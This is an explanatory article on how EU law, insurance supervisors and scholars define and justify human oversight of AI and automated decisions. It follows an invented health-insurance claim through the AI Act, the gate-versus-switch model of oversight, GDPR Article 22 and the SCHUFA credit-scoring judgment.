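# How regulators define human oversight of AI decisions in insurance and other regulated sectors

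## What is human oversight of an AI decision?

Human oversight of an AI decision means the arrangements that let people monitor the software behind the decision, judge its outputs and intervene. Insurers use such software to price policies and sort claims. Banks use it to grant credit, hospitals to read scans, and public bodies to work out who qualifies for a benefit. Many laws and official documents tell these organisations to keep a person involved, but often don't specify which person, at what point, or with what power.

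An AI decision system is software that produces a score, a recommendation or a decision about a person or case by inference from data. The EU's AI Act, the 2024 law that regulates AI according to risk, also uses inference to define AI. Its definition, in the European Commission's *Article 3*, covers machine-based systems that infer from their input how to generate an output. A fixed rule that rejects every claim filed after ninety days involves no such inference. Some authorities use a broader definition. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which monitors how EU institutions handle personal data, includes plain rule-based programs because an organisation can also automate its decisions with predefined rules and no AI. The EDPS's *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) defines oversight as at least one person actively monitoring the system's operation, evaluating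 its decisions and being able to intervene.

### One claim, from submission to complaint

In an invented case, Vera Novak, 71, has private health insurance in an EU country and has just had a hip replacement. Her surgeon prescribes three weeks in a rehabilitation clinic. She sends her insurer the clinic's estimate of €6,300, the hospital's discharge form and a letter from the surgeon.

The insurer runs every claim of this kind through a system bought from a software company. The system compares the form and billing codes with several years of past claims and gives Novak's claim 31 points out of 100 for medical necessity. (Health insurers call the check on whether a treatment is medically necessary, and therefore covered, utilisation review.) The system recommends denial for scores below 40, a threshold set by the insurer, and gives "suitable for outpatient therapy" as the reason in this case.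 A claims handler, on her fifty-third case that day, opens the claim, looks at the score and the reason, and clicks to confirm. The insurer sends the refusal that evening.

Novak makes a reasonable complaint. The surgeon's letter explains that she lives alone on a fourth floor without a lift and cannot get to outpatient sessions. But the letter was a scanned attachment. The system does not process attachments, and the handler never opened this one.

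Under the AI Act, the software company is the provider because it developed the system and put it on the market under its own name. The insurer is the deployer because it uses the system under its own authority. If the insurer had built the system for its own use and under its own name, it would be both. The EU amended the Act in 2026 but did not change these two definitions, as the July 2026 text in Eduverse's *Subject matter, scope, definitions, AI literacy* shows.

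Novak is the affected person, the person the system's output is about. The overseer is anyone whose job is to monitor the system or check its outputs. This might be the claims handler, her team leader, an analyst who watches the system's statistics, or all of them. The Act's scope extends to affected persons in the Union, but the 68 definitions that the European Commission reproduces include neither "affected person" nor "human oversight". Article 14 of the Act sets out what oversight of certain systems must achieve but does not define it.

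### Where a person could have acted

*Artificial Intelligence Governance Principles* (2021) defines human oversight in insurance broadly, as any direct human involvement in the design, operation, maintenance, adaptation or application of an AI system. It was written by the Consultative Expert Group on Digital Ethics in insurance, a panel of outside experts convened by EIOPA, the EU's authority for insurance and occupational pensions. The definition covers three stages: design, when people build and configure the system; operation, when they run and monitor it; and use, when they apply its output to a case like Novak's.

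At the design stage, the software company's developers chose the past claims used to train the system. If earlier handlers had refused rehabilitation to anyone who could walk thirty metres, whatever their housing, the system would have learned to do the same, and a developer who knew the trade might have noticed. The insurer could also have acted at this stage. The expert group recommends guardrails, which are built-in limits on what a system may change or decide before a member of staff has checked it. In Novak's case, it would have been enough to bar the system from recommending denial while the file contained an attachment it had not processed.

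Someone at the insurer could have monitored the system's outputs while it was in use. The expert group suggests that staff review metrics on these outputs, for instance to see how a system treats vulnerable customers. A chart of refusals by age and household might have shown that elderly people living alone were being refused more often, months before Novak's hip replacement changed her routine.

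For claims handlers who use an AI system's output, the expert group proposes that in some cases the output should have no effect until a person has validated it. An insurer could apply this rule to claims above a certain sum, suspected fraud, or claims from vulnerable customers. The group wants insurers to consider more than money when they choose which claims need validation, since a modest claim can matter a great deal to the claimant.

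The EDPS considers real-time oversight the most consequential kind, because a person can still stop the output before it does harm. Novak's handler was the last person who could stop the letter. But her screen showed a score and a short reason, and other people had decided months earlier that she would see those and not the surgeon's letter. The EDPS also warns that oversight cannot make up for a system that was poor to begin with.

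Some insurance decisions do not benefit from a person's involvement at the time they are made. The expert group argues that similar risks should get similar prices, so an employee who adjusts one customer's premium by hand may make pricing less fair. People can help more by testing the pricing model and examining its results across many customers.

### Oversight and review

When Novak complains about the refusal, the insurer gives her file to a second employee, who opens the surgeon's letter and approves the clinic. This is human review, in which a person re-examines one decision after it has been made, usually because the person affected has asked. Review is one part of oversight. The expert group considers an appeals process involving people a sensible precaution for claims, where the typical harms are a wrongful refusal or an unfair settlement.

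Review and other forms of oversight catch different problems. The second employee corrects Novak's case but may never learn that the system ignores attachments. The next forty patients with a letter from their surgeon then get the same refusal, and those who don't complain, because they are ill or assume the insurer must know best, get no review. An insurer that offers only a complaints desk therefore relies on its customers to find its errors. An analyst who monitors the system may find that its recommendations agree with those of experienced doctors in 97 per cent of cases and be satisfied, even though Novak is among the other three per cent. Monitoring alone leaves customers like Novak without a remedy.

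### In the loop, on the loop, in command

The best-known terms for how people oversee an AI system come from the High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence, an independent panel that the European Commission set up. The group published its Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI on 8 April 2019, according to IRIS Merlin's *High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence publishes Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*. One of the guidelines' seven requirements is human agency and oversight, for which the European Commission lists three approaches: human-in-the-loop, human-on-the-loop and human-in-command.

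The group defined human-in-the-loop as a person's ability to intervene in every decision cycle of the system, which it said is often neither possible nor desirable. Novak's insurer had this arrangement for denials. Human-on-the-loop meant that people can intervene while the system is being designed and monitor it in operation, as the insurer's analyst does with her charts. Human-in-command meant that people can oversee the system's activity as a whole, including its economic, social, legal and ethical effects, and decide when and how to use it. The insurer's board exercises command when it decides whether software should recommend denials of rehabilitation at all.

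These descriptions are imprecise. A "capability to intervene in every decision cycle" could equally describe a handler who must confirm each denial or one who may object but need not do anything. EIOPA's experts saw that publications drew the lines differently, so they dropped the distinction and used all three expressions for human oversight in the broad sense. That avoids a dispute over terminology, but readers can no longer tell from these expressions exactly what an insurer has put in place.

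### Gates and switches

*Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) sets aside the loop metaphor and proposes a more precise test based on cause and effect. The test is whether, while the system is running, a decision could be made without the person.

A person is in the loop of a decision process when no run of that process can effectively produce a decision without that person's contribution. A person is on the loop when the process produces a decision by default, meaning when nobody outside it steps in, but that person could intervene to prevent, modify or override the result or the process itself. Baum and Laux compare the person in the loop to a gate and the person on the loop to a switch.

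Novak's handler is a gate because no refusal letter goes out unless she clicks to approve it, even if she has never disagreed with the system. If the insurer changed one setting so that refusals went out at six in the evening unless she objected, she would become a switch, although she would have the same screen and the same files. If she were off sick, claims would pile up under the first setting, but under the second the refusals would go out without anyone having looked at them.

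An older scale of automation, published by Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens in 2000, puts these two arrangements at adjacent levels. At level 5, the computer acts if the human approves. At level 6, the human has a limited time to veto the action before the computer carries it out. On the scale, level 6 is just one more step up in machine authority, but for Baum and Laux it gives the person a different kind of role.

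Asking whether an insurer "has a human in the loop" makes little sense until someone names the decision, because one person can oversee different decisions in different ways. Suppose an insurer's system automatically pays claims that score above 80 points, and a claims handler can stop a payment within the hour. The same handler must approve any denial before it takes effect.

People on the loop can also act at different times, and Baum and Laux distinguish three forms:

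- In the synchronous form, a person can intervene before the individual output takes effect. The handler with a veto until six o'clock is an example. The length of the wait does not matter: if the insurer held all refusals until Friday and a team leader went through the pile before it went out, that would still be synchronous.
- In the asynchronous form, a person looks at what the system has done and changes what it will do. Once a month a quality team reads a sample of old refusals, discovers the unopened attachments and has the software company fix the fault. Later patients benefit. Novak's letter went out weeks ago.
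- In the anticipatory form, people set limits before the system runs. The line at 40 points is one such limit, and a ban on recommending denial while an attachment is unprocessed would be another.

Because the anticipatory form looks a lot like ordinary design, Baum and Laux require that the limits concern a live decision process in a particular setting and, above all, that people can revisit them after seeing how the system behaves. If the insurer can move its line from 40 to 30 when too many sound claims fail, the line counts as corrective human involvement. A choice that nobody can revisit during the system's life is only design. The distinction is easier to draw because "running" means different things to the two companies. For the software provider, the system is running from first delivery until retirement, including while the insurer configures, uses and inspects it in repeated rounds.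 Moving the line is therefore a design decision for the insurer but a change to a system already in service for the provider.

Baum and Laux expect that anticipatory control will still work where systems act too fast, or on too large a scale, for anyone to follow individual decisions, but they have not tested this.

Novak's complaint does not clearly fit any of these forms. The review was not synchronous, because it came after the refusal had taken effect. Asynchronous oversight is meant to change the system's future behaviour, but this review changed only her own case. The reviewer could count as a switch with a long delay if a refusal were treated as provisional until the period for complaints ended, though a patient who had already cancelled her place at the clinic would not see it as provisional.

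### Why neither position is enough

A gate shows only that the decision needed somebody's contribution. The handler on her fifty-third case clicked to approve the output without judging it, so Baum and Laux would say that she was in the loop but provided no oversight. They reserve the word "overseer" for a person who is systematically prepared, and in a position, to consciously monitor the AI's operation and intervene where necessary, so as to substantially reduce its risks.

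The power to stop an AI decision can also fail as oversight. A handler's right to veto refusals until six o'clock is useless if she has four hundred to review by then, or if her screen does not show what is wrong with them. She must also stay attentive while the work goes well and she has no part in it. If she does, reading a file and letting a sound refusal go out unchanged still counts as oversight, because she would have stopped a bad one. According to Baum and Laux, much of effective oversight consists of this kind of attentive restraint.

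The dispute starts with Baum and Laux's conclusion that oversight is by nature a switch, and that a person who must act for the process to run is, in that role, part of the process. EIOPA's experts, by contrast, list mandatory validation by a person as an oversight measure. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) separates a task layer, where people do the work with the help of AI, from an oversight layer, where people monitor that work and intervene in it. In its hospital example, the radiologist who reads scans with an AI tool belongs to the task layer, and the senior radiologist who audits the diagnoses belongs to the oversight layer. By analogy, Novak's handler belongs to the task layer, and the insurer still needs somebody to oversee the handler and the software together.

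Whether the handler is an overseer depends on whose definition is used, and a good deal of confusion about "human oversight" in insurance comes from this case. The layered account has a practical advantage because it requires another person to review the handler's confirmations. If an insurer treats the handler as its only overseer, nobody is there to notice that she confirms everything.

Gaube and colleagues divide the oversight layer into three types. Real-time oversight corrects single outputs, systemic oversight looks at many cases together and leads to retraining or redesign, and compliance oversight enforces legal and contractual duties. Baum and Laux recommend a similar arrangement when, as is common, one person both runs the process and oversees it. They see conflicts of interest in that dual role and a risk of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough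 checking. If the insurer cannot afford a second person for every claim, an independent reviewer can at least study patterns across claims, and the software can show the handler where her judgment departs from an independent benchmark.

Using a system can also change the handler's own judgment. Baum and Laux distinguish complementary intelligence, where a person could have reached the same judgment by independent means, from hybrid intelligence, where the judgment partly consists of what the system has supplied. A handler who reads the surgeon's letter before looking at the score is using complementary intelligence. After three years of scores, she may have come to see patients as the system sorts them, by billing code and walking distance, and stopped considering housing relevant. She could still overrule the system, but she would be judging by the factors it uses and would be less able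 to catch its errors than she was in her first week.

According to a checklist from the EDPS (2026), how well oversight works depends heavily on how an organisation designs and carries it out, and processing with a high risk to people's rights calls for more formal and robust arrangements than other processing.

### What binds an insurer and what does not

The documents that call for human oversight differ greatly in legal force. A statute is a law that a legislature has passed, and it binds everyone within its scope. In Britain or the United States, a regulation is usually a more detailed rule that a minister or an agency makes under powers from a statute, and it is also binding. EU regulations rank below the EU's treaties and apply in every member state without national laws to put them into effect. The European Parliament and the Council pass some of them, including the AI Act, much as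 a legislature passes a statute. The European Commission adopts others, called delegated regulations, to fill in the detail of other EU laws, and these are closer to British and American regulations.

Supervisory guidance explains how a supervisor interprets existing law, but does not itself create new legal duties. EIOPA's *Opinion on Artificial Intelligence governance and risk management* (2025) is an example. Its footnotes cite the law it relies on, including a 2015 delegated regulation on how insurers must govern themselves and a 2022 regulation on digital resilience in finance. The Bundesnetzagentur, a German federal regulator, states that the guidelines on what counts as an AI system are not legally binding. An insurer that ignores guidance may still have to explain to its supervisor how else it meets the underlying duty.

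An ethics principle is binding only if a law or contract adopts it. The 2019 guidelines and the 2021 insurance report contain principles of this kind. According to the report's cover note, its views are those of the panel's members and not necessarily EIOPA's. A resolution on human oversight from the Global Privacy Assembly, the international forum of data protection authorities, also creates no duties for insurers. The EDPS says its 2025 paper offers no legal interpretation.

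Human oversight was one of seven ethical requirements in the 2019 guidelines. It is now a legal requirement under Article 14 of the AI Act for high-risk AI systems, meaning those whose uses carry the Act's strictest duties short of prohibition. Novak could not take her insurer to court over the 2019 guidelines. The Act has legal force, but only for the systems and duties it covers, and not all of it applies yet. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), in an update from October 2026, gives 2028 as the year it takes full effect.

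## Why do regulators want a human to oversee the machine?

Regulators and ethics bodies give several reasons for human oversight, often without separating them. In one sentence of the Global Privacy Assembly's *Resolution on meaningful human oversight of decisions involving AI systems* (2025), data protection authorities credit oversight with making institutions more accountable and AI systems more reliable, finding bias, making decisions easier to explain and contest, adapting systems to changing conditions, and building trust. An insurer has to separate these goals before it can act on them, because a handler who confirms refusals one at a time may help with some and do nothing for the others.

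Three international texts go into more detail. UNESCO (2021), the United Nations agency for education, science and culture, asks its member states to apply its recommendation on AI ethics voluntarily. The OECD's *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019) is a political commitment without legal force. Ministers from the organisation's mostly wealthy member countries revised it in 2024. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 states that is separate from the EU, drew up a treaty on AI and published an explanatory report on it in September 2024. The treaty places duties on states, which then decide what to require of insurers.

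### Errors, unfamiliar cases and bias

The simplest reason for oversight is that a person may stop an error before it does harm. Amoroso (2025), in *Is There a Human Oversight Requirement in the AI Framework Convention?*, describes the overseer as a fail-safe. AI systems misinterpret context, generative ones produce false statements that sound certain, and a small manipulation of the input can make the output very wrong. Amoroso thinks a person can prevent or mitigate most of these failures, but only with the power to intervene while the system is running. This view of oversight is narrower than that of EIOPA's experts, who also include people's work at the design stage.

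If the aim is to prevent harm, the check has to come early. The Global Privacy Assembly considers oversight unlikely to be meaningful when a person can seek recourse only after feeling the effects of the decision. UNESCO wants a human to make the final determination where the effects are irreversible or hard to reverse. The refusal Vera Novak received is close to irreversible, since a successful complaint two months later cannot give her back the weeks after surgery. But an insurer can refund a €40 overcharge on a premium, so a later check may be enough in that case.

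Some cases go wrong because they differ from those the system learned from. The Global Privacy Assembly warns that automated decisions can assume that past conditions still hold. The OECD names human oversight as a safeguard against uses outside a system's intended purpose and against misuse, whether deliberate or not. Suppose Novak's insurer started using a system built on orthopaedic claims to process claims from stroke patients. A handler could notice that the system's reasons made no medical sense, but someone more senior would have to take the system off those claims. The OECD also wants mechanisms for overriding, repairing or retiring a system that behaves in undesired ways.

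Unfamiliar cases need to reach someone who is allowed to decide them on grounds the system does not use. This does not require a person to read every claim, but a person or a rule must first recognise that a file is unusual. The system treated Novak's file as ordinary because it had never processed the letter that made it unusual.

Bias is easier to see across many cases, as in the analyst's chart of refusals by age and household, than in a single claim. A handler sees one claim at a time, and each refusal may look defensible. An analyst who finds a gap between groups still has to work out whether medical need explains it.

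The Council of Europe says bias can come from developers' stereotypes, the model, the training data, and the setting in which an organisation uses the system. It also lists automation bias, so a human overseer can be a source of bias as well as a remedy for it. The Global Privacy Assembly recognises that badly applied oversight can introduce bias, and asks organisations to have overseers document their decisions, especially when they reject an output. For example, if handlers tend to overturn refusals for patients whose doctors write fluent letters, the insurer will only find out by studying the overrides as well as the system's outputs.

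### Letting the person challenge the decision

The OECD asks those who run AI systems to give people adversely affected by an output the information they need to challenge it. UNESCO says people should be able to see the reasons for a decision that affects their rights and freedoms, and to make submissions to a designated member of staff who can review and correct the decision.

By challenging a decision, Novak can expose errors, supply facts about her life that nobody at the insurer knows, and object to the standard itself. Even if the system had read the surgeon's letter and correctly concluded that she could manage exercises with a therapist, she could still argue that a patient's housing ought to count. Someone who only checked the decision for errors against the insurer's own rule would never raise that objection.

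She needs notice, reasons and a reviewer to challenge the refusal. The Council of Europe points out that people may not become aware of the harm, or may lack the information to use their rights, because the organisation knows much more about the system than they do. The reason in Novak's letter, "suitable for outpatient therapy", was wrong, but she could see from it what to contest. A letter that said only "medical necessity not established" would have given her almost nothing to answer.

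The reviewer should be someone other than the first handler, who has a decision to defend, and should not start from the score. A reviewer who starts there may stay close to it, a risk the Global Privacy Assembly calls anchoring, the pull of the first piece of information on a later judgment. The reviewer also needs the power to change the result, and without it can only listen to Novak.

States have disagreed about how far this reason should become a legal right. According to Amoroso, the first draft of the Council of Europe's treaty, from June 2022, included a right to human review of decisions that an AI system made or substantially informed, where they could affect a person's rights or legal interests. It also included the option, where appropriate, of dealing with a human. The right to review had been removed by July 2023, and the option of dealing with a human had been removed by December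 2023. The final text requires effective procedural guarantees but does not mention human oversight. The drafters met in private, but Amoroso cites reports that the United States, which took part as a non-member, opposed binding language on human involvement.

Human oversight remains in the explanatory report, where the Council of Europe gives it as an example of an effective guarantee and says that such guarantees "should" include it. Amoroso reads "should" as a preferred approach, not an obligation. The Global Privacy Assembly notes that some data protection laws do give people a right to obtain human intervention, express their point of view and contest certain fully automated decisions.

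### Keeping someone answerable

When software contributes to a decision, everyone involved can blame someone else. The software company tells Novak that the insurer chose the threshold of 40 points. The insurer blames the score, and the handler says she followed the recommendation. The Council of Europe therefore asks for clear lines of responsibility and decisions that can be traced to specific individuals or entities. The OECD asks for datasets, processes and decisions to be traceable, so that someone can later analyse an output and answer questions about it.

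These texts do not require an individual to take the blame. UNESCO wants it always to be possible to attribute responsibility to "physical persons or to existing legal entities", which include insurance companies, but not to the AI system. Inside the company, though, a named person still needs to be answerable. The Global Privacy Assembly recalls an earlier resolution in which it urged organisations to identify a human who can hear people's concerns and trigger an evaluation of the decision process.

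That person must be able to change or suspend the system. Novak can call the handler named on the refusal letter, but the handler cannot move the threshold or suspend the system. The head of claims may be able to, and so is the better person to name.

A serious objection to this reason for oversight is that a human in the process may make it easier to avoid responsibility. *Humanwashing* (Wilson, Swana and colleagues, 2026) criticises the use of "human in the loop" as a label that makes a system sound safe without explaining what the human does. It cites the researcher Ben Green's argument that oversight policies let public agencies adopt flawed algorithms and shirk accountability for the harm. It also notes that the EU's proposed AI Liability Directive, since withdrawn, left out systems in which a human played a role, which gave firms a reason to say that a human was involved in theirs.

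The best answer to Green's objection is to keep responsibility with the organisation whatever the overseer does. The Global Privacy Assembly takes this position, and adds that organisations should judge overseers on their diligence, not on how the decision turned out. It also says that oversight will not adequately remedy a fundamentally flawed system. On that view, the insurer is responsible for choosing the software and cannot blame the claims handler instead. This works in principle, but it will not stop a firm from using the label of human oversight anyway, so someone outside the claims department needs access to the records.

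### More than a data point

Some reasons for oversight would remain even if the system made few mistakes. UNESCO grounds its recommendation in human dignity, the equal and intrinsic worth of each person, and says that people who interact with AI systems or receive help from them should never be "objectified". The Council of Europe says that the use of AI should not dehumanise individuals or reduce them to "mere data points", and that dignity requires acknowledging the complexity of a person's identity, experience, values and emotions. The legal article *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* argues that the treaty's principles, including dignity and oversight, can guide the development of human rights standards more widely.

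Neither body explains how a human overseer protects dignity. The argument is probably that an organisation making an important decision about Novak should take her circumstances seriously, which requires someone who can consider what the system wasn't designed to process and respond to her when she objects.

The argument from dignity is much stronger for claims than for pricing. An insurer deciding a claim for treatment has to judge whether this patient needs this treatment, and it cannot do that properly while ignoring her circumstances. To set a price, it only has to estimate what people with similar risks are likely to cost. Insurers have always treated people as data in this way, pricing policies by age and claims history, and few customers would call that degrading. If dignity required individual attention everywhere, it would rule out most of the insurance business, including much that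 is done without computers.

A routine signature is a harder problem. Novak's handler is human, but she clicked without opening the letter, and it's hard to see what Novak gained from that. The click may even have made matters worse, because a letter that mentions a human decision-maker implies that someone considered her case when nobody had. Amoroso says that human involvement must not be a "solely symbolical contribution". Wilson and colleagues note that the philosopher Linda Eggert, writing about lethal weapons, lists dignity among the problems with the popular idea of "meaningful human control".

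A defender of oversight can accept all this and still argue for keeping the handler. Her signature fails because she paid no attention, so the remedy is to have her pay attention. People are treated with dignity when they have the chance to be heard by someone who must consider what they say and can act on it. A short conversation with the second employee might do more for Novak than many approvals given without attention.

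But the insurer could buy a better system that reads scanned letters and takes account of the fourth floor. It would examine Novak's circumstances more closely than the tired handler did, so anyone who thinks dignity consists in careful attention should prefer it. Those who still want a person must argue that a human gives her something more, such as a reply from somebody who can take responsibility for the refusal and understands what it is like to be stuck upstairs. That view is respectable, but the official texts assert that dignity matters without arguing that a human adds anything to it.

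### Public trust and the running of the firm

According to the European Commission's summary of the EU's 2019 Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI, trustworthy AI should be lawful, ethical and robust. The OECD calls trust a key enabler of digital transformation and hopes that companies will come to compete on trustworthiness.

Trust is an awkward reason for oversight, because an insurer can win it without deserving it. Mentioning human experts in a brochure may reassure customers as much as real checks do, and it costs less. UNESCO puts it better by saying that people should have "good reason to trust" that AI systems bring benefits. Good reasons require evidence that outsiders can examine, such as how many refusals the insurer overturns on complaint and what an independent audit found. UNESCO also extends human oversight beyond individual overseers, such as claims handlers, to "inclusive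 public oversight" where appropriate.

Sound management gets less attention in the ethics texts as a reason for oversight. The OECD comes closest by asking organisations to manage risk systematically at every phase of a system's life and to cooperate with suppliers and users. The risks it names, including bias, safety, privacy and labour rights, are mostly to people rather than to the organisation itself. An insurer also has its own reasons to oversee a system, because approving too many claims costs it money and refusing too many brings complaints and lawsuits. This oversight is a job for the board and senior staff, who need reports on how the system performs and the authority to change it.

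### What each reason calls for

None of these bodies pairs every reason with an arrangement, but each reason limits what will serve it.

| Reason | A body that gives it | Arrangement it calls for |
|---|---|---|
| Stop errors before harm | Global Privacy Assembly | A check before the decision takes effect, by someone who can stop it |
| Handle unfamiliar cases | OECD | A rule that sends odd files to a person, and power to withdraw the system |
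| Find bias | Council of Europe | Comparison of outcomes and overrides across groups |
| Allow challenge | UNESCO | Notice, reasons, and a fresh reviewer who can change the result |
| Keep someone answerable | Council of Europe | Records, a named person with power, and liability that stays with the firm |
| Respect the person | UNESCO | A real hearing and a reply to what the person said |
| Deserve public trust | OECD | Evidence that outsiders can check |
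| Manage the firm well | OECD | Regular reports to managers who can change or retire the system |

The Global Privacy Assembly accepts that some processes produce too many decisions, or produce them too fast, for anyone to monitor each one, and suggests that organisations analyse samples instead. Sampling can reveal bias or a drop in quality, but it does little for claimants whose files were not sampled.

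### If the system errs less than the person

The case against a human check is strongest when the system is more accurate than the human. Wilson and colleagues cite a survey by Vaccaro and colleagues of more than a hundred studies, which found that humans and AI together did worse on average than the better of the two alone. Combining them tended to reduce performance when the AI was better than the human and improve it when the human was better.

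A human reviewer can introduce more errors than they correct. Suppose an insurer's system gets 30 of every 1,000 claims wrong. A handler checks them all, corrects 12 of those errors, and wrongly overturns 20 of the 970 correct decisions. The insurer now makes 38 errors, eight more than the system made without review.

Let *e* be the system's error rate, *c* the share of its errors that the handler corrects, and *f* the share of its correct outputs that she makes wrong. Checking reduces the number of errors only if *e* × *c* is greater than (1 − *e*) × *f*. With an error rate of 3 per cent and a handler who corrects 40 per cent of the errors, *f* must be below about 1.2 per cent. For the same handler, this limit falls as the system improves, to about 0.4 per cent at an error rate of 1 per cent.

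Amoroso replies that people and machines fail in different ways. He attributes this to a "semantic gap", meaning that AI systems detect statistical patterns but do not understand what their inputs and outputs mean. He expects human judgment to remain irreplaceable for the foreseeable future. That explanation is contestable, and the prediction is risky given how quickly AI systems are improving. But his reply depends on neither. It holds as long as the handler has information the system lacks and can use it to catch errors the system would keep making.

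This suggests checking fewer claims. Suppose 50 of the 1,000 files contain an attachment the system cannot process, and those files account for 15 of its 30 errors. If the handler reads only those files, corrects 12 errors and makes one correct output wrong, the total falls to 19. The insurer could also let her overturn refusals but not approvals. Her mistakes would then cost the company some money, but no patient would lose treatment because of them.

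Amoroso argues that states have a duty to require human oversight, even though the treaty does not mention it, because human rights law obliges them to limit foreseeable risks to people's rights. His argument assumes that human involvement makes violations less likely. If a particular check adds errors, the duty to limit risk is no reason to require that check and may be a reason to forbid it.

This objection is weaker against letting people challenge decisions. A good average record doesn't resolve Novak's complaint. By requesting a review, she can also give her own account of what went wrong, which the system may never have had. The reviewer may make mistakes too, but an insurer that finds many of them should improve the review before it considers abolishing it.

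## When does the law treat a decision as made by a machine alone?

If Vera Novak went to court over her refused claim, her insurer would probably reply that a claims handler had approved the refusal. Under EU data protection law, the handler's click may not count as meaningful human involvement. Without such involvement, the refusal would be a solely automated decision. Organisations may make such decisions about people only in a few situations, and Novak would have rights that she would not have if a person had made the decision.

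The rule is Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data, which has applied since May 2018. It gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" that has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Automated processing includes software that follows fixed rules, so an insurer can't avoid Article 22 by showing that its system isn't AI. Rijo (2026), in *Explaining automated decision-making*, traces the idea to a 1978 French law that barred courts from basing an assessment of human behaviour solely on automated processing.

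### The rule and its exceptions

Article 22 applies only if there is a decision, it rests solely on automated processing, and it has legal or similarly significant effects, according to *Judgment of the Court (First Chamber)* (2023) from the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), the EU's highest court. Novak's refusal is clearly a decision, and it meets the third condition because it settles whether her insurer pays €6,300 under her contract. The only real doubt is whether the handler was involved enough that the decision was not solely automated.

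With pricing, the doubt is more often about whether the decision affects people significantly. An Amsterdam court held in 2021 that Uber's automatic matching of drivers with passengers did not significantly affect the drivers, as De Clercq's *Amsterdam District Court rules on automated decision making Uber* reports. A Dutch foundation, WIE International, argues the opposite in a 2026 collective claim, which covers the allocation of rides and the automatic setting of drivers' pay. Insurers that set premiums by software face the same question. Adding €4 to a travel policy hardly counts as a significant effect, but quoting a young driver four times the usual premium might, if it means he can't drive to work.

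Although Article 22 is worded as a right, the CJEU treats it as a prohibition in principle, so Novak's insurer could be in breach even if she never invoked it. An organisation may take a solely automated decision only if the decision is necessary to enter into or perform a contract with the person, EU or national law authorises it, or the person has given explicit consent. European data protection authorities read "necessary" narrowly, so an insurer can't rely on the contract exception just because software is faster.

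An organisation that relies on a contract or on consent must at least let the person obtain human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision. If it relies on a law, that law must contain suitable safeguards, and the CJEU has held that these include the same three rights. People can also ask for meaningful information about the logic involved. Rijo reports that in February 2025 the CJEU interpreted this as an explanation of the procedure and principles the organisation actually applied. An organisation that claims trade secrecy must put its claim before an authority or a court rather than refuse to answer.

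Even under the exceptions, an organisation may not base a solely automated decision on health data unless the person explicitly consents or a law allows it for reasons of substantial public interest. If Novak's health insurer let the software decide without its handlers, its contract with her would not be enough to permit this. A home insurer that uses no health data could try to rely on the contract alone.

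Under the GDPR, a person can therefore be involved before or after an automated decision, and insurers can easily confuse the two roles. Article 22 does not apply if someone is meaningfully involved before the decision is made. It still applies if someone only reviews the decision afterwards, as the second employee did after opening the surgeon's letter, though that review provides the human intervention the article requires. If no exception covered the original refusal, a careful review two months later would not make it lawful.

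### Token involvement

The GDPR does not define how much a person must do for a decision to stop being solely automated. The Article 29 Working Party, a group of the EU's data protection authorities, tried to settle this in guidelines adopted in October 2017 and revised in February 2018. The European Data Protection Board, which replaced the group, endorsed them in May 2018.

In the guidelines, the authorities took the view that an organisation cannot avoid Article 22 by fabricating human involvement. In *Leg het me nog één keer uit*, the legal scholar Metikoš (2023) summarises their test as requiring involvement that is more than symbolic and comes from someone with the authority and competence to change the decision. Lecture slides on Zwenneblog (2022) quote a passage stating that a decision is not solely automated if a person reviews the process and takes other factors into account in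 making the final decision.

The authorities were more demanding about the review that a customer can request after the decision. Their 2017 draft called for a thorough assessment of all the relevant data, including anything the customer adds, according to the law firm Hunton's *Article 29 Working Party Releases Guidelines on Automated Individual Decision-Making and Profiling*.

Novak's handler had the power to reject the recommendation, but she considered only the score and the short reason on her screen. Under the authorities' interpretation, the refusal was probably solely automated. She was what Baum and Laux call a gate, so a person can be causally necessary to a decision without meeting the legal test for human involvement. However, the guidelines are only supervisory guidance, and the courts decide what Article 22 means.

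### When the score is already the decision

The CJEU's 2023 SCHUFA judgment concerned a score that one company produced and another acted on. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, uses the past behaviour of people with similar characteristics to estimate how likely someone is to repay a loan. A lender refused a loan to a woman, whom the court calls OQ, after SCHUFA had sent it negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA what data it held on her and wanted some of it erased as incorrect.

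SCHUFA told OQ her score and outlined its method, but withheld the individual factors and their weights as trade secrets. It said that it only supplied information and that its business partners made the decisions. If that was right, OQ could not get an explanation from anyone, because SCHUFA had made no decision to explain and the lender generally would not know how SCHUFA had calculated the score.

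The CJEU closed this gap by ruling that calculating the score is itself a decision if the score plays a "determining role" in whether the person gets credit. The German court that referred the case had found that banks almost always refuse a loan when the score is too low. SCHUFA may therefore produce such scores only under one of the exceptions in Article 22, and people like OQ can ask it about the logic involved.

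The legal website Verfassungsblog (2023) notes that nobody disputed that Article 22 covers decisions to refuse credit, or that SCHUFA produced its scores automatically. It was less clear that a score could itself be a decision, and on that point the CJEU relied on the German court's account of how banks behave. The judgment therefore gives no general figure for how often a lender must follow a score before the score becomes decisive. The CJEU also did not have to ask whether the bank's employees had reviewed OQ's application properly, because once the score counted as the decision, only SCHUFA's automatic processing mattered.

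### An underwriter who follows a bought score

The same thing can happen in underwriting, where an insurer decides whether to insure a person and on what terms. Suppose a home insurer buys a risk score for each applicant from a data company, which calculates it from past claims, address and payment record. An underwriter sees the score and the application form. The insurer's manual suggests declining anyone who scores below 300 but leaves the choice to her. Jonas Berg scores 270, and she declines him. Last year 500 applicants scored below 300, and the insurer's underwriters declined 488 of them.

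On these figures the score probably plays a determining role. If losing the cover affects Berg significantly, for instance because his bank won't lend on an uninsured house, the data company made an automated decision about him when it calculated his score of 270. The company then needs one of the exceptions in Article 22. It has no contract with Berg, but the article refers to a contract with "a data controller" (an organisation that decides why and how to use personal data), so the company could argue that the contract he wanted with the insurer is enough. Otherwise it needs his explicit consent or a law that authorises the scoring. It must also be able to explain the logic of the score to him, which the underwriter can't do.

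Now suppose that the underwriters order a survey of every house with a low score, read the results and accept 210 of the 500 applicants. The software and Berg's score are the same, but the data company has a much better argument that it only supplies information, because its legal position depends on what its customers do with the score. A company that sells to ten insurers may be making decisions about people for some of them but not others, and it will not know which unless it asks how often they depart from the score.

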